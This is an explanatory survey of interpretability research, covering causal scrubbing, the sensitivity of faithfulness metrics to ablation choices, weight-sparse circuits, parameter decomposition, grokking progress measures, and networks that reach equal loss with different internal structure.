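Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test than checking faithfulness alone, because it also tests claims about what each head computes. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so researchers can swap those activations between inputs and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) divides the test into two requirements. If two values of a component have the same meaning according to the explanation, swapping one for the other should not harm the model's performance. If a component is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its value with its value on any other input should not harm performance either.

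If the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, their outputs on a sentence about Mary and John should be interchangeable with their outputs on a sentence about Alice and Bob, provided the repeated name comes second in both. This hypothesis would fail the test, because Wang and colleagues found that the heads also carry the name itself, although the position matters more. Ablating the heads would only have shown that they are important.

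A vague explanation passes easily. If it treats every component and every difference in activation as relevant, it allows no swaps, so nothing is tested. A successful result therefore means little unless the explanation was specific enough to allow many swaps. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another network checks whether parentheses are balanced.

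The strictest version treats every path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this approach impractical. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, then go through or bypass the MLP block. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the 12 layers.

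### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Most researchers use cheaper tests, which give different results depending on how they are set up. Miller and colleagues identify six choices:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| Type of part | Whole components, single edges or complete paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise or the value from another input |
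| Token positions | All positions or only specific ones |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier circuit studies found that no two made all six choices the same way. The last two choices determine which result supports the proposed circuit. In a normal run, ablating the circuit should make performance collapse, while ablating everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, while restoring everything else should not.

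Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. The score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the method. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions specified for the circuit. Ablating individual edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Ablating specific edges at specific positions, which is closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the omitted edges together reduced the logit difference.

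The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, or a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

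An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. The IOI circuit was faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores become this extreme when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. A good explanation should work on each input, so a report should include the spread of scores as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiled program, so the correct circuit is known. One model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and breaks the model. Earlier researchers had included the edge in the correct circuit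 and then searched by resample ablation, so their algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts is not enough to define the best circuit, because the ablation is part of the task. This is right for constant signals, since people can reasonably disagree about whether an IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all. But some methods are still better than others. A claim about edges should be tested by ablating edges, and an average that changes with the number of sentences used to compute it, as they found in this case, needs a larger sample.

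### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues tested whether finding different circuits in two searches means that the model uses two mechanisms. Their task required the model to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained five words, a target, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, after which the model had to produce the target. Conditions differed only in how common the words were in the training data. The researchers used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran ACDC on three separate samples of each in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

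The circuits looked somewhat specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. Some edges appeared only in the circuits for one band.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found for only one band were specialised by adding them to the core of edges common to all five conditions. If they were specialised, they should have helped mostly on words from that band. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the same band.

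A small advantage for the same band remained, and it was statistically significant. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation and lost its significance under mean ablation. Their own figures make this less convincing. The table gives the advantage in percentage points:

| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
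| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

In the three largest models, zero ablation left accuracy near chance regardless of which edges were present, so it could not have revealed an advantage. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was two to four times as large as under resample ablation, and it fell short of significance only because the results were noisier. The edges helped almost as much on every other band, which is much stronger evidence against specialisation than these null results.

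Repeating the search on new samples of the same kind of input also produced different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, but a circuit found on one sample performed about as well on the other samples. As with the pair of interchangeable edges, ACDC seems to select one of many circuits that work equally well. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that recur. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

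The method can detect real specialisation. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules used different components. The same tests then found differences in structure and function.

The study also shows how much a lenient test can inflate faithfulness scores. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its components, including edges that the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues did this for the common core in Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%, so most of the lenient score came from edges outside the proposed circuit.

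### Weight-sparse transformers

Attention heads and MLP blocks may be the wrong parts to ablate, since each can have many functions. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to address this by training models with smaller and more separate mechanisms. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections.

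They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream. They set each removed part to its mean value over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

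The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the signal's sign determines the closing mark. This explanation is far more detailed than a list of heads. Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits and left the rest of the model intact. Performance dropped severely, so by this test the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

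Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation describes the original model, because the test doesn't rely on ablation.

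Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against three objections from the researchers who developed causal scrubbing:

- **It can create unnatural states.** Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on parts that are supposed to be irrelevant, and that unnatural states should do harm much more often than good.
- **Its effects are unpredictable.** They expect this to add noise and make circuits look worse on average, not better.
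- **It removes variation that the model may need.** They checked for this by removing the circuit itself and confirming that performance collapsed.

They also argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than patching between matched inputs. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both inputs in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them leaves information about the name unchanged, so it misses the part of the circuit that carries it. Replacing activations with their mean over the training data removes this information.

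The first two replies are reasonable for an ablation chosen without regard to its effect. But training a mask means searching a huge number of possible ablations for one that keeps the loss low, and this search could select the rare unnatural states that help to do so. Gao and colleagues also rescale the pruned model's final logits to improve its predictions, but say they are unsure whether this is justified in general. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduces their main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's true computations.

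Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits also fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing. A test that replaced irrelevant parts with their values on other inputs was much harder to pass than mean ablation, and values with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable only in some tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of the team, points out that the IOI circuit contains more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each, while the sparse circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. It adds that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests its author can think of.

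Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so sparse training is unlikely to produce leading models. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

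### Parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead look for separable parts in a dense model that has already been trained. Their method, developed at the company Goodfire and first published in May 2026, writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each subcomponent U_cV_cᵀ measures the input along one direction, V_c, and writes a proportional amount along another, U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting all the subcomponents.

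A separate network estimates the importance g of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m with any value between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay intact, one with 0.4 can shrink to 40% of its strength, and one with 0 can disappear. Δ always has an importance of 0. The model's predictions should stay the same for every permitted combination of masks.

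This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would classify both as unimportant. Removing either alone changes the logit, so the stricter rule classifies both as important.

Nobody can test every combination, so training uses two samples of them. The full loss has five terms:

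| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under randomly chosen masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under masks chosen to do as much damage as possible |
| Importance | High importance values, so that few subcomponents are necessary for each token |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens, so that unrelated jobs become separate |
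| Remainder | A large Δ |

The method searches for damaging masks by starting with permitted values and adjusting them by gradient ascent. Pruning a sparse model instead searches for ablations that do little harm, so the search for damaging masks is much less likely to make the result look better than it is.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever important. An average token needed 205 of them. The table shows the validation loss without Δ, and how much of the original model's training would have been enough to reach the same loss:

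| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents intact | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

About 2% of the live subcomponents are enough to keep the loss within 0.23 of the original model's. However, the original model reached the same loss after only 12% of its training, so the selected subcomponents miss much of what it learned later.

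Many of the subcomponents in the attention layers span several heads, which suggests that a circuit made of whole heads can split up a mechanism and include unrelated ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned about the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. With the same number of active parts, their decomposition method reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders, which are simpler trained substitutes for MLP blocks, when each method had its usual training objective, but not when the objectives were matched.

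The requirement that any combination of unimportant parts can be removed holds only approximately. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after the search for damaging masks ran for 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the worst masks make the model confidently wrong as well as removing information.

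Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would be undesirable. It may also be unrealistic, since a search over thousands of subcomponents can make many tiny effects add up when they would normally cancel. But without a principled limit on the strength of the search, it is unclear how much damage should count against a decomposition.

Even a perfect score on these losses would not guarantee completeness. If either of two subcomponents is enough for a prediction, the solution with the lowest loss gives one an importance of 1 and the other an importance of 0. The predictions then survive every permitted ablation, even though the subcomponent with an importance of 0 is a working backup. The losses also don't test what any subcomponent computes, so researchers' explanations of the subcomponents still need a test such as causal scrubbing.

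## When loss and internal structure diverge

Ablation can test an explanation of a finished network by comparing the network with an ablated version of itself, as in the previous section. It can also compare networks that have the same loss, such as checkpoints from one training run or networks trained separately.

### Two cases and their tests

A network may reorganise during training while its validation loss stays flat. To detect this, an experimenter saves copies of the network at intervals, applies the same ablation to each, and plots the ablated loss alongside the ordinary one. If the ablated loss rises or falls while the ordinary loss stays flat, the network's structure has changed.

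Two separately trained networks may reach the same loss with different structures. The experimenter should first compare their outputs input by input, because networks with equal average loss can make different mistakes or differ in confidence. If the outputs agree, applying the same disturbance to both networks can reveal an internal difference.

In both cases, the hidden difference matters in practice if it predicts something measurable, such as later accuracy, performance on a new task or resistance to damage. The memorising networks described earlier, for instance, were less resistant to ablation than ordinary ones. A difference that predicts nothing measurable may only be another way of computing the same function.

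### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training examples and generalising to new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied it in a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap round at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

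The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds:

1. It turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places a on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
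2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs with the standard identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough, because with k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

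To test this account, Nanda and colleagues ablated frequencies instead of components. They arranged the logits for all 12,769 pairs in a grid and used a Fourier transform to rewrite the grid as a sum of waves, which they could delete individually. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly. Deleting all the other waves lowered the loss by 70%. They also removed the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the key frequencies. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

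### Restricted and excluded loss

Applied to copies saved during training, the same ablations give two measures of progress:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the logits. It is low if the network has a working addition circuit.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are missing. It is low if the network can still answer from memory.

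Excluded loss works because memorised answers have no regular pattern and are therefore spread over many frequencies. Removing five of them hardly affects a network that memorises, but it disables one that uses the circuit. The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
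| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Training and test loss both stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs while the network replaced one way of answering with another. The sudden improvement came only after the circuit had formed.

Test loss can stay high even when the network contains a working circuit, because the memorising parts still affect the answer. Suppose that on an unseen pair the circuit puts the right answer 3 logits ahead, but the memorising parts add arbitrary amounts of up to 10 to other answers. The network will usually be wrong. Restricted loss is computed with most of this interference removed, so it reveals the circuit. The circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually removes the memorising parts. Without weight decay or some other regularisation,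 these networks did not grok.

Here the hidden change preceded a large rise in test accuracy, but using it to predict that rise requires hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues learned the five frequencies from the finished network. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. The researchers also measured how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which requires less hindsight because it doesn't depend on knowing which ones. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. They acknowledge that they cannot predict when the change will happen.

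### Do these measures give advance warning?

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tried restricted and excluded loss on a network that receives two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of inputs, so an experimenter can specify before training which part of the output to keep.

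In the four runs examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Excluded loss rose only around the same time. The checkerboard pattern was also nearly absent from the last hidden layer until then, so an unused circuit apparently did not exist there earlier. The long period of visible circuit formation in modular addition is therefore not a general feature of grokking.

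Lin and Wang did find an earlier change using another method. They copied the network at many points on the plateau, raised or lowered each copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, restored the original setting, and recorded when the copy generalised. For copies made early in the plateau, the size of the weight decay change had no consistent relationship to the delay before generalisation. For later copies, larger increases in weight decay led to earlier generalisation, and larger decreases delayed it more. This ordering appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%.

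The ordering is good evidence that the training process had changed, but it is not a usable warning because it can be seen only after the altered copies have generalised, and mapping one run took 3,310 copies. On this task, only 105 of 1,000 runs had a long enough plateau and a sharp enough rise to qualify, and Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 of those. They found the same ordering in modular addition, where they did not need to select runs.

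Measures that don't depend on the task would be more widely useful. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) propose several, all based on splitting a network at its last layer. The layers before it produce a representation of the input, and the last layer, the readout, converts that representation into scores. To find their main measure, the critical dimension, they project the representations onto a random space with fewer dimensions and check whether a linear rule can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half of the time, so a lower value means the classes are easier to separate.

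They trained MLPs and transformers on modular addition, on combining permutations, and on a parity task in which only three of 40 inputs matter. In every combination of task and network, the critical dimension fell before test accuracy began to rise. This early drop made up roughly 20–80% of the total drop on training examples and 5–50% on test examples. So the representations were already improving, and measuring this required no knowledge of the algorithm. But the total drop is known only at the end, so a falling curve during training shows progress but not how much remains.

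The same measures cast doubt on one reported case of grokking, in which a network learned to read handwritten digits after a long delay. The researchers had multiplied its initial weights by more than four and trained it on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues fitted a new linear readout to the network's representations at each stage. Before the delayed improvement, the readout's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representations were getting worse. Under standard training, the delay and both signs of worsening disappeared.

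This case has been called spurious. The unusual training setup cannot be the whole reason, because grokking on modular addition also depends on the setup, and the delay disappears when the network has enough training data. The difference is that the representations improved during the delay in modular addition but deteriorated in the digit network, and test loss can stay flat in either case.

### Following attention heads through training

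The refined local learning coefficient (LLC) applies this idea to individual components. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use it to follow attention heads in a small language model. The coefficient measures how precisely training has fixed a set of weights. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss differs from the current loss by less than t. Then

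λ = −log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches zero.

If the loss depends on one weight w as w², the loss is within t of its minimum when w is within √t of zero. Halving t shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so the coefficient λ is ½. If the loss depends on w as w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A component with a high coefficient therefore takes more information to specify, and the coefficient has been interpreted as a measure of complexity.

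In practice, the coefficient is estimated by sampling many weight settings near the trained ones and multiplying the average rise in loss by a constant. It can be refined by varying only the weights of one head and by measuring the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code. The paper describes the procedure as a kind of ablation that makes typical small disturbances to the weights instead of removing an activation.

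The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP blocks. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then separated into groups. These groups matched the heads' functions, which had been identified independently. Some heads attended to the previous token, some continued repeated sequences (induction heads), and most memorised common phrases. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more phrases ended with higher coefficients, while induction heads, which follow a simple rule, ended with low ones.

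Functions also moved between heads, which is hard to detect from overall loss. At step 8,500 of about 50,000, a head in the first layer completed phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a head in the second layer did this instead.

The model's two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text but different coefficients on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that the head with the higher coefficient on code had specialised in patterns common there. They tested this by ablating each head and looking at the tokens where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient, those tokens did involve more punctuation and special characters.

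They then compared the coefficient with zero, mean and resample ablation throughout training. All three ablations distinguished several of the same types of head, and a head's importance usually followed a similar curve under each. One exception was a head whose importance peaked early under zero ablation but not under the others. Resample ablation separated the types most clearly, and its final ranking of heads was very close to the coefficient's. The differences were small enough that they used mean ablation elsewhere.

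Neither ablation nor the coefficient was better throughout. Ablation more clearly picked out one first-layer head that behaved unusually for much of training, while the coefficient more clearly picked out one of the induction heads. Ablation usually takes less compute. The coefficient has a firmer theoretical basis, but the theory assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely mid-training. Nobody knows the coefficient's true values for a transformer, so the researchers trust the order of the estimates more than their size. Three further training runs gave similar curves.

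### Equal loss, different transfer

Developers often compare language models by their validation loss, assuming that a lower loss means better performance on later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with models that had almost exactly the same loss. The researchers generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could achieve. They then trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to this minimum.

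To measure transfer, they trained a simple linear classifier on a model's internal representations for a new task. For text generated by an artificial grammar, the task was to identify a hidden grammatical category in each sentence. The table compares an ordinary model, a model whose training included an extra objective designed to harm transfer, and a hypothetical model whose representation is simply the list of correct probabilities:

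| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| List of correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The hypothetical model has the lowest possible loss and the worst transfer. Predicting the right probabilities is therefore not enough for these tasks. The ordinary model's representations contain useful information about the grammar that is harder to extract from its predictions.

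The model trained to transfer badly shows that such differences are possible, but not that they arise in normal practice. Two other comparisons are closer to normal practice. Accuracy on the later tasks kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models also transferred better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on three kinds of text, but they may have had an advantage because a wider representation gives the classifier more dimensions to use.

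Flatter models transferred better. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by summing the curvature of the loss over all the weights, so a lower sum means a flatter model. On a third task, the ordinary model had a sum of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the one trained to transfer badly had a sum of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As model size increased, the sum fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

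They also explain why training might favour flat models. Each step uses a small random batch of text. Even at the lowest possible loss, the missing word is uncertain, so every batch pushes the weights slightly away from the minimum. They prove that these pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and that the weights therefore drift towards flatter regions with the same loss. For a simple language of matching brackets, they also prove that the flattest solution transfers perfectly.

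Springer and colleagues later found that overtraining makes models harder to fine-tune, so more training does not always help. Their overtrained models were also more sensitive to noise in the weights, which means the loss curved more sharply. In both studies, sharper models transferred worse, but longer training had opposite effects on sharpness. A plausible reason is that the models trained on artificial text had almost nothing left to learn, so the drift towards flatness dominated, while Springer and colleagues' models were still learning.

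Flatness is also an imperfect measure of structure, because it can change when the function does not. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, u and v, and its loss is (uv − 1)². At any minimum, the summed curvature is 2u² + 2v². This is 4 when both weights are 1 and about 200 when they are 10 and 0.1, although both networks compute the same function. Comparisons of flatness are most reliable between networks with the same design and similar training. Even then, these experiments show only a correlation, because none of them changed a model's flatness while keeping everything else fixed.

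### Fractured and entangled representations

Networks with equal loss can still differ slightly in output, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are practically identical on every possible input. Each network draws one picture, pixel by pixel, by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting its colour. Plotting a single neuron's activation at every pixel shows what that neuron contributes to the picture.

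One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights of the networks that generated those pictures and sometimes added neurons. Nobody set a target in advance, but one line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull.

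The evolved and trained networks produce pictures that look the same, but their neurons behave differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

To test whether this matters, they varied one weight at a time across a range of values, a graded form of ablation. In the evolved network, changing some weights altered a meaningful feature, such as the height of the mouth or whether the skull winked, and left the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, changing weights distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one idea (here symmetry) in several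 disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent change together. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, including in large models, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and further learning.

The two networks differ measurably in how they respond to weight changes, although the evidence is mainly visual. The evolved network would probably be easier to adapt to a new face, but the weight sweeps don't test this directly. A direct test would be to fine-tune both networks on a second skull and compare how many examples and steps each needs.

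Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might also be well organised, but along combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They looked at the main directions of variation in its activations and moved its weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways. This is reasonably good evidence that these trained networks weren't organised along combinations of neurons either.

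The comparison is less informative about large models. The detailed analysis covers only the skull and two other pictures, and people guided the evolution of all three evolved networks by choosing attractive pictures over many generations. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The trained network was trained on only one skull, so its data didn't show that a mouth can vary in height while the rest of the face stays the same. A large model is trained on many examples of most things. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and suggest testing this.

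Their evidence from language models also concerns a different situation. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but consistently got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different procedures for the two, but because its accuracy also differed, the example doesn't show equal performance with different internals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues reply that wider training might have hidden the fracture without repairing it, as in the skull. That is possible, but then correct answers cannot count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the model.

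### Different algorithms or different descriptions

Research on modular addition is a reason to be cautious about claims that two networks differ internally. After the work on grokking, researchers found what seemed to be two distinct algorithms for the task. Networks with a "clock" circuit compute the angle of a + b, as in the steps above, while those with a "pizza" circuit average the points on the circle that represent a and b. Some networks seemed to contain both circuits.

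McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one general procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the sets well. Renumbering the inputs to suit each neuron's frequency makes neurons from clock, pizza and plain MLP networks look alike. At this level of description, the networks use the same method, though they carry out individual steps differently.

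The number of frequencies, in contrast, measurably affects how far the right answer's score leads the others. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with randomly chosen frequencies, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the right answer a clear lead, and the trained networks followed this pattern. In the earlier calculation for modulus 113, the right answer would lead the nearest wrong answer by only about 0.002 in a network with one frequency, compared with 2.4 in the five-frequency network. Both networks would get every sum right, but a tiny amount of noise in the scores could make the one-frequency network fail.
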